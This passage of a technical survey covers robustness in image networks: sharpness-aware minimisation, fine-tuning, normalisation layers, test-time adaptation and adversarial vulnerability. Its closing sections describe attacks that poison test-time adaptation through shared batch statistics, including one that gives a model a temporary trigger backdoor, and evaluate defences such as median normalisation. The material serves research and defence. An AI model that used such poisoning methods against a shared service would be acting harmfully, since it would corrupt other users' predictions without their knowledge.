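Benchmarks provide some support. In the PACS comparison above, SAGM, a variant of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), averaged 86.4%, 2.6 points above ordinary training. The stated uncertainties are 1.2 and 0.8 points, so chance could account for much of the difference. The theoretical support is weaker. Sun and Lin prove that SAM's expected generalisation gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for wide networks with one hidden layer, but only on fresh data from P. Their bound requires ρ to be no larger than 1/(ηT²), where T is the number of steps. It also holds at ρ = 0, which is ordinary gradient descent, so it gives no reason to prefer SAM.

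It is also unclear whether flatness produces the gains. A network that multiplies its input by a and then by b computes the same function for a = b = 1 as for a = 10 and b = 0.1. But a change of 0.01 in b alters the output ten times as much in the second case, so that solution is sharper by a simple measure. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, therefore relied mainly on measures unaffected by such rescaling. They trained three kinds of image network with and without L2 penalties, data augmentation and SAM, using matching random seeds.

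The regularised networks often reached sharper solutions than the unregularised ones, yet they were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to perturbed images. This was often true even of networks trained with SAM. Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the function a network has learned. When examples of two classes lie close together, the output has to change quickly between them, so a small change to the weights can move the decision boundary across an example. In their synthetic tasks, tighter boundaries produced sharper solutions even when the network generalised perfectly.

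Flatness was correlated with smaller generalisation gaps among the unregularised networks, so the measure carries some information. The study still gives good reason to doubt that SAM works by finding flat solutions. It did not test new domains or rare groups, so it leaves open how much SAM helps under those shifts.

### Fine-tuning and the starting weights

Most of the networks above began with pretrained weights. Updating all the weights on new data can damage features that the new data do not activate. Suppose a pretrained network computes the feature b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, and a new last layer multiplies it by v, which starts at 0. The correct output is x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is always 0 in the fine-tuning data.

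Training only the last layer gives v = 1, which is correct for every input. If gradient descent updates all three weights in very small steps, v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of −1, and training ends when v × b₁ = 1. That gives v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. The fine-tuning data give b₂ no gradient, so it stays at 1. The network is right whenever x₂ is 0, but in deployment it gives x₂ only 79% of the correct weight. This error arises because b₁ changed to compensate for a last layer that was still wrong, while b₂ did not change with it.

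Training the last layer first avoids the problem, because no error is left to correct when the other weights start to move. Another remedy is to penalise distance from the pretrained weights, with a penalty proportional to (b₁ − 1)² + (b₂ − 1)². Among the solutions that fit the data, this penalty is smallest at b₁ = b₂ = 1, which makes v = 1. An ordinary L2 penalty instead pulls the weights towards zero. Nothing in the fine-tuning data opposes that pull on b₂, so long training would gradually erase the network's ability to use x₂.

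Staying close to the starting weights helps only if the pretrained features suit the deployment. The table compares two sets of results, in per cent, for ordinary training on PACS. The frozen results come from *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* and the others from *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*.

| Domain left out of training | Pretrained features frozen | DomainBed results |
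|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 93.2 | 95.9 |
| Art | 66.0 | 86.2 |
| Cartoons | 51.8 | 76.0 |
| Sketches | 37.6 | 77.1 |

DomainBed normally fine-tunes the whole network. The two papers' set-ups differ in other ways too, but a gap of nearly 40 points on sketches is hard to explain without the frozen features. Pretraining on photographs produces features that suit photographs, and fine-tuning on art and cartoons seems to teach the network something useful about sketches. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same limit using ImageNet images whose textures had been replaced. Retraining the last layer on these images raised the share of decisions based on shape rather than texture from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training a whole network on them gave 81.4%. A developer therefore has to judge whether the data in deployment will be more like the fine-tuning data or the pretraining data.

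### Adversarial perturbations and rare groups

Earlier work found that adversarial training can increase reliance on shortcuts. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show that it can also reduce it. They analyse a linear classifier on data with a core feature that always reflects the label and a shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of training examples. To make the mathematics tractable, they train one classifier on clean data, use it to perturb every example, and train a second classifier on the perturbed examples.

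When the limit applies to each input value separately, the perturbation moves every feature by the same amount ε against the label. If each feature has an average size of 1, the average of label times feature falls from 1 to 1 − ε for the core feature and from 2ζ − 1 to 2ζ − 1 − ε for the shortcut. With ζ = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, this average falls by 25% for the core feature and 50% for the shortcut. With ζ = 0.95 and the same ε, the reductions are nearly equal, at 25% and 28%.

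This simple calculation matches the main result of Wang and colleagues, who found that such perturbations reduced reliance on a moderately strong shortcut across a broad range of conditions. With a very strong shortcut, they helped only when the core feature was easier to separate. Limiting the total length of the perturbation more often harmed rare groups, possibly because the perturbation then falls mostly on the feature with the largest weight. If that is the core feature, the second classifier relies more on the shortcut. Standard adversarial training showed the same patterns, but only on synthetic data built to match the theory. Whether deep networks would benefit similarly on Waterbirds is untested.

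## Normalisation layers under shift and small perturbations

Normalisation layers, which engineers add mainly to stabilise training, also affect robustness. Developers can adjust some of them to a new distribution without labels, which takes little effort and helps with certain kinds of shift. But image networks with normalisation layers are often more vulnerable to small adversarial changes to the input, and researchers disagree about why.

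### How the layers work

A layer of an image network computes many channels. Each channel is one feature, such as an edge at a particular angle, measured at every position in the image. During training, batch normalisation takes all the values of one channel in the current batch, computes their mean μ and variance σ², and replaces each value x with

γ × (x − μ)/√(σ² + c) + β

The constant c is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The network learns the scale γ and the offset β, so training can give the channel a different mean and spread if that lowers the loss. For example, the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, so they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 before the network applies γ and β.

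A deployed network may receive one image at a time, and its answer shouldn't depend on which other images arrive with it. The training program therefore keeps a running average of the batch means,

stored mean = (1 − τ) × [old stored mean] + τ × [batch mean]

where τ is a small fraction, and does the same for the variances. In use, these stored statistics take the place of μ and σ², so the layer just multiplies each channel by one fixed number and adds another.

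Other normalisation layers use one input at a time and need no stored statistics. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over all the features of one input, or of one token in a language model. Group normalisation splits the channels of one image into groups and normalises each group separately. Root-mean-square normalisation divides the features of one input by the square root of their mean square, without subtracting the mean, so 2, 4, 6 and 8 become 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46.

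ResNets and most other convolutional image networks use batch normalisation. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, usually use layer normalisation. The Llama and Qwen3 language models in the poisoning experiments use root-mean-square normalisation. Evidence about batch statistics therefore applies directly to many image networks but not to language models like these. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely publish which normalisation they use.

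Batch normalisation also acts as a regulariser. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) attributes this effect to the randomness of the batches. The mean of 32 independent values varies from batch to batch by about 18% of their standard deviation (1/√32), so an image gets slightly different normalised values each time it appears with different images. The network therefore can't fit a training example by relying on the exact value of an activation, and has to give the right label over a range of values. With 512 values per batch the variation falls to about 4%, and with stored statistics there is none.

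### When the stored statistics no longer fit

Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in training, but a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25 in fog. A value of 1.5 is then one standard deviation below the channel's mean, but normalising with the stored training statistics leaves it at 1.5, well above the average that later layers were trained on. If the next step sets negative values to zero, as in most image networks, it removes about half of the channel's values in training but almost none in fog. Re-estimating the statistics on foggy images fixes this, since 1.5 then becomes (1.5 − 2)/0.5 = −1.

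An estimate from a handful of images is unreliable, so Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mix old and new statistics:

mean = [N × (stored mean) + n × (new mean)] / (N + n)

The same formula gives the variance. n is the number of new images, and N is the number of images the stored statistics count for. With N = n, the foggy channel gets a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.625. The value 1.5 then normalises to 0.63, between the uncorrected 1.5 and the correct −1.

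Schneider and colleagues tested this on ImageNet-C, a benchmark made by applying 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and snow, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. Its standard measure, the mean corruption error, measures a network's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a much older network. For each kind of corruption, the tested network's total error over the five severities is divided by AlexNet's, and the 15 ratios are averaged. A score of 76.7% therefore means that the network makes, on average, about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet.

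That was the score of an ordinary ResNet-50. Re-estimating its statistics on all the images with a given corruption and severity lowered the score to 62.2% and raised accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%, without labels or any change to the weights. A single image lowered the score to 71.4% when its statistics were averaged with the stored ones, which counted for most of the average. Without the stored statistics, it took about eight images to do better than no adaptation. Benz and colleagues independently reported a similar gain, from 39.2% to 48.7% accuracy with 32 images.

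A ResNet-50 with group normalisation scored 72.4%, better than the unadapted network but much worse than the adapted one. Group normalisation stores no statistics that could go out of date or be corrected by adaptation. Schneider and colleagues suggest that corruption still shifts the activations inside such a network, and that this shift is harder to repair. They conclude that batch normalisation itself is not the reason networks fail on corrupted images.

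The gain disappeared in networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images. Adaptation cut the score from 66.6% to 56.7% for a network trained only on ImageNet. With Instagram pretraining, the same architecture's score barely changed, from 51.7% to 51.6%, and a larger version's score rose from 45.7% to 47.3%. Pretraining on so many images may already have made the activations less sensitive to corruption.

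Adaptation also requires a shift that is the same across many images. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, adaptation reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1% to 60.9%, while the group-normalised network's error was 57.3%. Adaptation did not help on Recht and colleagues' replication of ImageNet, which fits their explanation that the new images were harder rather than different in style. On ImageNet-A, the set built from a ResNet-50's mistakes, the error stayed above 99%. In such cases the problem seems to be the features the network uses, and rescaling channels does not improve them.

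The normalisation statistics can also be used to estimate accuracy without labels. The further a corruption moved them from their stored values, the more errors the network tended to make. An estimate based on this distance is reliable only for familiar corruptions. It was off by 1 to 2 points when Schneider and colleagues fitted it to the same corruption, and by 5 to 15 points when they fitted it to another of the same general type.

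### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. The simplest form re-estimates the normalisation statistics. TENT, a widely used method, also updates the scales γ and offsets β by gradient descent to reduce the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the network assigns all probability to one class.

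*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) compares these methods on CIFAR-10 images with the same 15 corruptions, using batches of 200. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Severity | No adaptation | Re-estimated statistics | TENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9 | 90.4 | 90.9 |
| 3 | 74.9 | 86.5 | 87.6 |
| 5 | 56.5 | 79.6 | 81.4 |

Over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity, re-estimation gained 12.2 points and TENT gained 13.3, so most of TENT's benefit came from re-estimating the statistics. Guha Majumdar and Saha do not treat TENT's lead as established, because the confidence intervals overlap. This seems too cautious, since TENT was ahead at every severity. The intervals are wide mainly because some corruptions leave more room for improvement than others, which affects both methods alike.

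Although accuracy rose on average, each method lowered it in six or seven of the 75 conditions, mostly mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast on which the unadapted network was already at least 90% accurate. When there is almost no shift to correct, an estimate from 200 images is probably a noisier version of the stored one. Re-estimation also helped unevenly, adding 25.9 points on noisy images but only 4.6 on images with simulated weather.

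These tests suit adaptation because each batch is large, contains one kind of corruption and has a natural mix of classes. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Adapt in the Wild*, identify batch normalisation as a main cause of instability when any of these conditions fails:

- **Mixed shifts.** If half of a batch is foggy and half is clear, the channel above has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.625. After normalisation, the clear images average −0.78 and the foggy ones +0.78, when both should average 0.
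- **Small batches.** With four independent values, the estimated mean is typically off by half a standard deviation. A batch-normalised ResNet-50 adapted with TENT did much worse once batches had fewer than eight images.
- **Skewed classes.** Suppose a channel averages 2 for cows and 0 for camels. In a batch made up only of cows, re-estimation subtracts the 2 and removes the evidence that they are cows.

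Networks with group or layer normalisation were more stable under these conditions, but adaptation could still make them fail. Assigning every image to the same class with full confidence is the easiest way to reach zero entropy, and a group-normalised ResNet-50 did this under severe noise. Niu and colleagues reduce the problem by skipping uncertain images, favouring flat solutions as sharpness-aware minimisation does, and restoring the original parameters if entropy falls too low.

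Work from 2026 mostly confirms this. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that updated statistics still gave better overall results than fixed ones. According to *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026), updated statistics account for most of the gain from adaptation in batch-normalised networks, but can be counterproductive when a batch mixes several domains. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, calls reliance on the batch size unrealistic and describes a method that estimates statistics from each image and refines them with a running average of earlier ones. Anyone who can add images to the stream can influence the statistics, whichever method is used to update them.

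Adaptation also takes time. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) tested nine adaptation methods on ImageNet-C under various time limits. If a camera delivers images at a fixed rate and a slow method handles only half of them, the method must be twice as accurate on that half to match a network that doesn't adapt. The method that most often won without a time limit lost 211 of the 240 timed tests, and no other method won consistently. The paper cites earlier work by Alfarra and colleagues in which faster, simpler methods did better than sophisticated ones under time pressure.

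### Are normalised networks easier to fool?

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained networks with and without batch normalisation and compared their accuracy on ordinary images, images with random noise, and adversarial examples. The attack changed each image in 20 small steps that each raised the network's loss, and kept every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. The table shows accuracy in per cent. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers, and VGG8 is a small convolutional network.

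| Dataset and network | Batch normalisation | Ordinary images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, VGG8 | No | 92.6 | 83.6 | 27.1 |
| SVHN, VGG8 | Yes | 94.5 | 78.1 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | No | 87.9 | 79 | 52.9 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG8 | Yes | 88.7 | 73 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Mostly removed | 94.6 | 69 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Yes | 95.9 | 58 | 14.9 |

Batch normalisation made every network tested slightly more accurate on ordinary images but less accurate on noisy and attacked ones. On ImageNet, batch normalisation also lowered the top-five accuracy of four VGG networks under attack by 8.5 to 11 percentage points.

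The evidence about natural corruption is weaker. On ImageNet, two of the four VGG networks scored about 4 to 5 points higher on images with random noise when they used batch normalisation. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, batch normalisation raised the average error over 19 corruptions by only about 2 points. It consistently reduced accuracy on noisy images, but it improved the Wide ResNet's accuracy by 4.9 points on images with altered contrast and 2.8 points on images with snow. The title's claim is therefore well supported for adversarial examples, but not for distribution shift in general.

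### Three explanations

Galloway and colleagues attribute the harm to lost information about distance. Within a batch, normalisation turns the values 1, 2 and 3 into the same numbers as 10, 20 and 30, so later layers receive the same input for a weak signal as for a strong one. In a deep linear network with random weights, two classes of points that started out separate were mixed together by the 14th layer with batch normalisation, but stayed separate without it. This explanation can only apply to training, because in use the stored statistics are constants, and multiplying a channel by a fixed number and adding another destroys no information. Any lasting harm must come from the weights the network learned while its batches were being rescaled.

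Awais, Shamshad and Bae (2020), in *Towards an Adversarially Robust Normalization Approach*, argue that attacks reduce accuracy because they shift the activations, as fog does, so the statistics stored from clean images no longer fit. When they normalised attacked CIFAR-10 images with the statistics of the attacked batch instead, a ResNet-20's accuracy rose from 23.1% to 46.6%, but its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.1% to 87.2%. On MNIST, accuracy under the same attack rose from 7.7% to 69.3%.

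Awais and colleagues overstate these results when they conclude that the vulnerability disappears, since 46.6% is still far below 87.2%. The gain was also much smaller for VGG16, from 53.7% to 57.6%. Part of the improvement may instead arise because a perturbation designed for a network with stored statistics works less well on a network that normalises differently.

A stronger objection comes from networks that store no statistics. In *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020) trained a ResNet-50 with each kind of normalisation and measured its accuracy with and without an attack. Instance normalisation treats each channel of each image separately.

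| Normalisation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.2 | 29.2 | 71.6 | 28.0 |
| Batch | 95.6 | 9.2 | 76.5 | 19.5 |
| Layer | 90.4 | 7.2 | 71.1 | 17.4 |
| Group | 92.6 | 6.4 | 74.7 | 20.3 |
| Instance | 93.4 | 10.8 | 68.0 | 13.7 |

Every kind of normalisation reduced robustness, so outdated statistics can't be the main cause. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the loss either, because layer normalisation also lowered accuracy on clean images.

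Benz and colleagues propose that normalisation makes networks rely more on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label on ordinary images but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. Non-robust features differ from shortcut features, which stop working when the distribution changes. To measure this reliance, the researchers compared the gradient of the loss at an image with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy of it. Throughout training, the two gradients pointed in less similar directions in networks with batch normalisation. Networks without batch normalisation also struggled to learn from a dataset that contained mainly non-robust features.

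The results across corruption types also fit this explanation. Networks without normalisation performed better under noise, which disturbs fine detail, and worse under fog and contrast changes, which leave much of the detail in place. This explanation accounts for more of the evidence than the other two. It describes what the networks learn but does not explain why rescaling activations should lead them to learn fragile patterns.

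### Adversarial training with and without normalisation

Most of these comparisons used ordinary training. Benz and colleagues found that, under adversarial training, batch normalisation had little effect on the similarity of gradients, which stayed high with or without it.

Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, found that batch normalisation layers can even improve adversarial robustness. They took a network with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and made it moderately robust by adversarially training only these layers, which typically hold less than 0.2% of a network's parameters (Vlaar, 2025, *BatchNorm Layers have an Outsized Effect on Adversarial Robustness*). The same procedure failed on a network whose other weights were random. Rescaling channels can apparently combine fragile features into a sturdier classifier, but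 only if the network has already learned useful features.

Removing the layers may still be better. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* argues that one set of statistics can't describe both the clean and the altered images used in adversarial training, the same problem as with the half-foggy batch. Its ResNet-50 without normalisation kept 74.06% accuracy on clean ImageNet images after adversarial training, only 2 points less than with standard training. However, in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), simply deleting the layers made networks more robust but noticeably less accurate and harder to train.

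### Exponential sensitivity in the worst case

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest possible ratio of a change in its output to the change in input that caused it. A small constant guarantees that small perturbations have small effects. A matrix of norm 1 never lengthens a vector, so a linear network built from such matrices has a constant of at most 1 at any depth. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that adding batch normalisation after every layer of such a network can make the constant grow exponentially with depth.

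The proof treats a whole batch as one input, a matrix with a row for each example and a column for each channel. Normalisation here divides each column by its length, but the result also holds for the usual version, which subtracts the mean first. The growth comes from two batches that are almost equal but differ in rank, the number of linearly independent columns.

Batches A and B each contain two examples with two channels. In batch A, the examples are (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the columns are identical and the rank is 1. In batch B, the second example is instead (δ, −δ), where δ is tiny but nonzero, so the rank is 2. Each layer applies a rotation, which has norm 1, to produce the new channels 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂ and −0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂.

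The first example becomes (1.4, 0.2) in both batches, and the second example in batch B becomes (0.2δ, −1.4δ). Normalisation then divides the first column by about 1.4 and the second by about 0.2, which returns the first example to (1, 1) and changes batch B's second example to about (0.14δ, −7δ). The difference between that example's two channels grows from 2δ to about 7.1δ, a factor of 3.57. Each further layer of the same kind multiplies the difference by 3.57 while it remains small, so ten layers multiply it by about 340,000. In batch A, the second example remains (0, 0) after every layer.

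Soleymani and colleagues prove the general case similarly. No layer can raise the rank of a batch, so a batch that starts with dependent columns keeps them. If a batch barely has full rank, some choice of rotations brings its columns steadily closer to perpendicular, until the batch is at least a fixed distance from every batch of lower rank. A linear classifier on top of the network can then separate the two batches by a clear margin, even though they originally differed by an amount exponentially small in the depth.

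### Worst case and typical case

The theorem shows that such networks and inputs exist, but not that they are common. Soleymani and colleagues tested two-channel networks whose weights they had chosen to produce the instability. The ratio of output change to input change grew exponentially with depth for specially constructed pairs of inputs, but hardly grew for random pairs of nearby inputs, even at the 95th percentile. The theorem also concerns plain stacks of layers, without the connections that let signals skip layers in a ResNet.

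The growth depends on dividing by the current batch's statistics, as a network does in training or when it adapts to its inputs. With stored statistics, each channel's multiplier is fixed but can still be large. If the stored standard deviation is 0.1 and γ is 1, the layer magnifies every change in that channel tenfold. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* reports that limiting the norms of the convolutional layers may achieve little if the batch normalisation layers remain unrestricted.

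Soleymani and colleagues also tested whether rank matters on real images. They treated each image as a matrix of pixels, which is close to low rank because a few patterns of rows and columns account for most of the picture. They added four kinds of noise of equal strength to images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. One kind changed every pixel independently, which raises the rank. Another only made the image's existing patterns stronger or weaker. The other two shifted whole rows or columns by random amounts.

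On all three datasets, batch-normalised networks withstood changes to the existing patterns much better than the other kinds of noise. Soleymani and colleagues take this as support for the rank mechanism, but the connection is weak. The theorem is about the rank of a batch, with one row per example, while the tests changed the rank of single images. Also, shifting whole rows or columns did much more damage than changing the existing patterns, even though it hardly raised an image's rank and sometimes lowered it by the measures they used. The results still show that the form of a perturbation matters as well as its size.

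On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, batch-normalised networks often stayed accurate under very slight noise, then lost accuracy abruptly once the noise passed a moderate level. Matched networks without normalisation usually declined more gradually. This agrees with Galloway and colleagues' results on noisy CIFAR-10 images. Both studies used random noise, and a deliberate perturbation could do the same damage at a much smaller size.

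## Poisoning through normalisation statistics

Re-estimating batch statistics at test time takes little compute and helps with some kinds of distribution shift, but it makes the predictions in a batch depend on one another, because every image contributes to the mean and variance used to normalise the whole batch. Anyone who can send inputs to a shared service that does this can therefore affect other people's results without changing their images or the training data.

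Suppose a batch contains 20 activations of one channel. Nineteen come from honest users and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's is 100. The batch mean is then 100/20 = 5, and the variance is

(19 × 1 + 100²)/20 − 5² ≈ 476

so the standard deviation is about 22. Two honest activations of −1 and 1 become −0.28 and −0.18, which leaves later layers very little to tell them apart by. The median of the 20 values is still close to 0.

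An activation of 100 is extreme, since pixel values have limits. A skilled attacker would shift many channels by moderate amounts, chosen so that later layers produce a particular wrong answer.

### Wrong answers about other people's images

Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) first demonstrated this kind of attack in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. The attacker must find malicious inputs that cause the model, after adapting to the batch, to give a chosen wrong label to one untouched image. This problem has the same nested form as data poisoning. Most adaptation methods change the weights only slightly per batch, so the researchers ignored those changes and attacked only the normalisation statistics.

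They assumed a powerful attacker who knows the model's current weights and can read the other images in the batch, as a malicious insider might. The attacker can't see the training data and doesn't need to know which adaptation method is in use. In the main tests, the malicious images could look like anything. The table shows the range of attack success rates, in per cent, across six adaptation methods with batches of 200 images.

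| Images | 5% of batch malicious | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 23.2–25.9 | 45.7–55.5 | 82.9–92.8 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 26.1–46.8 | 71.6–93.7 | 99.9–100 |
| ImageNet-C | 92.8–99.5 | 100 | – |

Ten malicious images were enough on ImageNet-C but not on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues suspect that networks with more batch normalisation layers are easier to exploit. On CIFAR-10, when a fifth of the batch was malicious and only the statistics adapted, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on a network with 28 such layers and 79.1% of the time on one with 16. The ImageNet network was deeper than either, which may explain part of the difference between the datasets.

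The same method can do general damage. With a tenth of the batch malicious, the error on everyone else's ImageNet-C images rose from 47.8% to 79.0%. The targeted attack can also work with less visible changes. With 32 malicious images, it still succeeded almost every time when no colour value could change by more than 8 steps out of 255.

### Attackers who see less

Su, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that such results may exaggerate the danger, because a user of a cloud service normally can't read other users' inputs or the weights of a model that keeps changing. They assume an attacker who knows only the original model and the service's answers to the attacker's own inputs. They also criticise Wu and colleagues' attack for tailoring its images to a particular batch. Their own attack targets the updates that adaptation makes to the weights.

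The next table gives the error on other users' images, in per cent, for four adaptation methods on severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Without adaptation, the error was 43.8%. The last column gives the error under the most damaging of seven attacks for each method.

| Adaptation method | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, under the new restrictions | Most damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 26.0 | 73.9 |
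| EATA | 18.0 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 17.7 | 18.3 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 17.8 | 19.1 |

The objection holds for the older attack, which did little once the attacker could no longer see the batch. But Su and colleagues also designed stronger attacks, and under one of them TENT did far worse than a network that never adapts. Their conclusion that adaptation is more robust than people had believed applies mainly to methods such as CoTTA and ROID, which use a slow moving average of the weights. They measured overall error, so their results provide little evidence about attacks meant to cause one particular mistake.

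Simple precautions reduced the damage. Under attack, plain entropy minimisation had an error of 73.9%. Skipping uncertain inputs reduced the error to 35.9%, requiring consistent answers on altered copies of each image brought it down to 20.1%, and averaging the weights over time brought it down to 19.8%, about the same as TENT's error without an attack.

*Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more recent attack that gets around some of these precautions. The attacker knows the original model but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's inputs. The attacker can also make a trigger appear in the victim's image, for example by putting a sticker on an object that the victim photographs. The model has no backdoor from training, and without the attack the trigger produced the attacker's chosen label less than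 4% of the time. Adding the attacker's images to the same batch in effect gives the model a temporary backdoor. The trigger then produced the chosen label 79% to 96% of the time on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C, depending on the trigger and the adaptation method.

Skipping uncertain inputs did not help, because the model was more confident about the malicious images than about honest ones. Averaging the weights, as CoTTA does, cut the attack's success rate to about 13%, but a simple change to the malicious images brought it back to about 41%. The attack depends on the service processing the malicious images in the same batch as the victim's.

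### Using the median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, replace the batch mean with the median. They prove that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as malicious values make up less than half of the total. The method requires no retraining and works with any adaptation method that re-estimates batch statistics.

Their tests gave the attacker the same powers as Wu and colleagues did, with 20% of the batch malicious on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet-C. The table shows results, in per cent, at the highest corruption severity when only the statistics adapt.

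| Centre and spread | CIFAR-10 error, no attack | CIFAR-10 attack success | ImageNet-C error, no attack | ImageNet-C attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 14.9 | 83.9 | 66.6 | 97.8 |
| Median and root mean squared distance from it | 15.2 | 19.2 | 69.6 | 0.4 |
| Median and median distance from it | 18.4 | 2.9 | 85.1 | 0.3 |

The middle row shows the method they recommend, which lowers ordinary accuracy by 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on ImageNet-C. Some loss is to be expected, because the network learned its weights with channels centred on their means, which can differ from their medians. For example, the lopsided set of values 0, 0, 0, 1 and 9 has a mean of 2 and a median of 0.

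This method still calculates the spread by averaging. In the batch of 20, it moves the centre back to about 0, but the spread is √[(19 + 100²)/20], or about 22, as before. The clean activations of −1 and 1 become −0.04 and 0.04, which are no easier to tell apart than with the mean. The proof covers only the centre, so the good results on ImageNet-C must depend partly on how real images can affect the activations.

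Taking a median for the spread as well closes this gap, but the error on ImageNet-C is then 85.1%, worse than the roughly 82% that Su and colleagues measured for the same kind of network without adaptation. Scale may explain part of the loss. For bell-shaped data, the median distance from the centre is about two thirds of the standard deviation, so dividing by it makes every activation about 1.5 times as large as the later layers were trained on. Park and colleagues' formula doesn't correct for this.

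The low success rates may also understate what an attacker could achieve. Attack programs use gradients to work out how to alter an image, and a median gives no gradient for any value except the middle one. Nguyen and Nguyen avoided this problem by preparing their images on the original model with ordinary batch normalisation, and the images still worked about 80% of the time against the median defence. They explain that images designed to shift the ordinary batch statistics can also shift the median-based ones. The proof allows for this because it guarantees only that the median stays within the range of the honest values, so the median can still move within that range. Park and colleagues did test an attack adapted to their defence, but it was weak even against ordinary batch normalisation, succeeding only 31.9% of the time compared with 72.4% for the unadapted attack.

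### Mixing in the training statistics

An attacker at deployment can't alter the statistics stored during training, so Wu and colleagues propose mixing these with the batch's statistics, as Schneider and colleagues did to steady the estimates from small batches. The stored mean and variance get a weight of τ, and the batch's get 1 − τ. With 200 images in a batch, τ = 0.6 gives the stored statistics the weight of 300 images.

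Accuracy on ImageNet-C fell only when τ rose above 0.6. Wu and colleagues also used only the stored statistics in the last few layers, where the attack distorted the batch statistics most. Together, the two measures cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images on an ordinarily trained network from 100% to about 50%, with little loss of accuracy. Starting from an adversarially trained network helped further.

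Mixing reduces the attacker's influence by a fixed factor but sets no limit on it. If the stored mean and variance are 0 and 1, setting τ = 0.6 in the batch of 20 lowers the mean from 5 to 2 but the standard deviation only from 22 to 14. An attacker can offset this reduction with more malicious inputs or more extreme ones. In Park and colleagues' comparison, Wu and colleagues' defence left attack success at 33.9% on CIFAR-10 and 32.2% on ImageNet-C. Adding the median reduced these figures to 8.8% and 1.1%. A service that must re-estimate its statistics from strangers' inputs would benefit from using both mixing and the median.

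### When every input is malicious

A median protects against poisoning only when most of the inputs are clean. Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, tested the case where an attacker has altered every incoming image. The attacker prepares the changes on a substitute model, without access to the deployed one. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over the four picture styles in PACS.

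| Method | Ordinary images | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 80.1 | 37.6 |
| TENT | 85.4 | 27.8 |
| TENT with the median | 83.8 | 25.0 |

Adaptation gained about 5 points on ordinary images and lost about 10 on attacked ones. The median made matters slightly worse in both cases.

Koziak and Guo's own defence makes several copies of each image using blurring and other filters, discards the copy that agrees least with the rest, and combines the predictions on the others. It kept accuracy at about 80% under attack and 85% without one. Most of the benefit came from filtering, since JPEG compression alone gave 75.8% under attack. The defence failed against an attacker who took the filters into account.

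### Models without batch normalisation

Most transformers normalise each input separately, so an activation of 100 in the attacker's input does not affect anyone else's. Adaptation methods that treat each image separately also prevent poisoning through shared statistics, but Wu and colleagues note that these methods usually perform worse.

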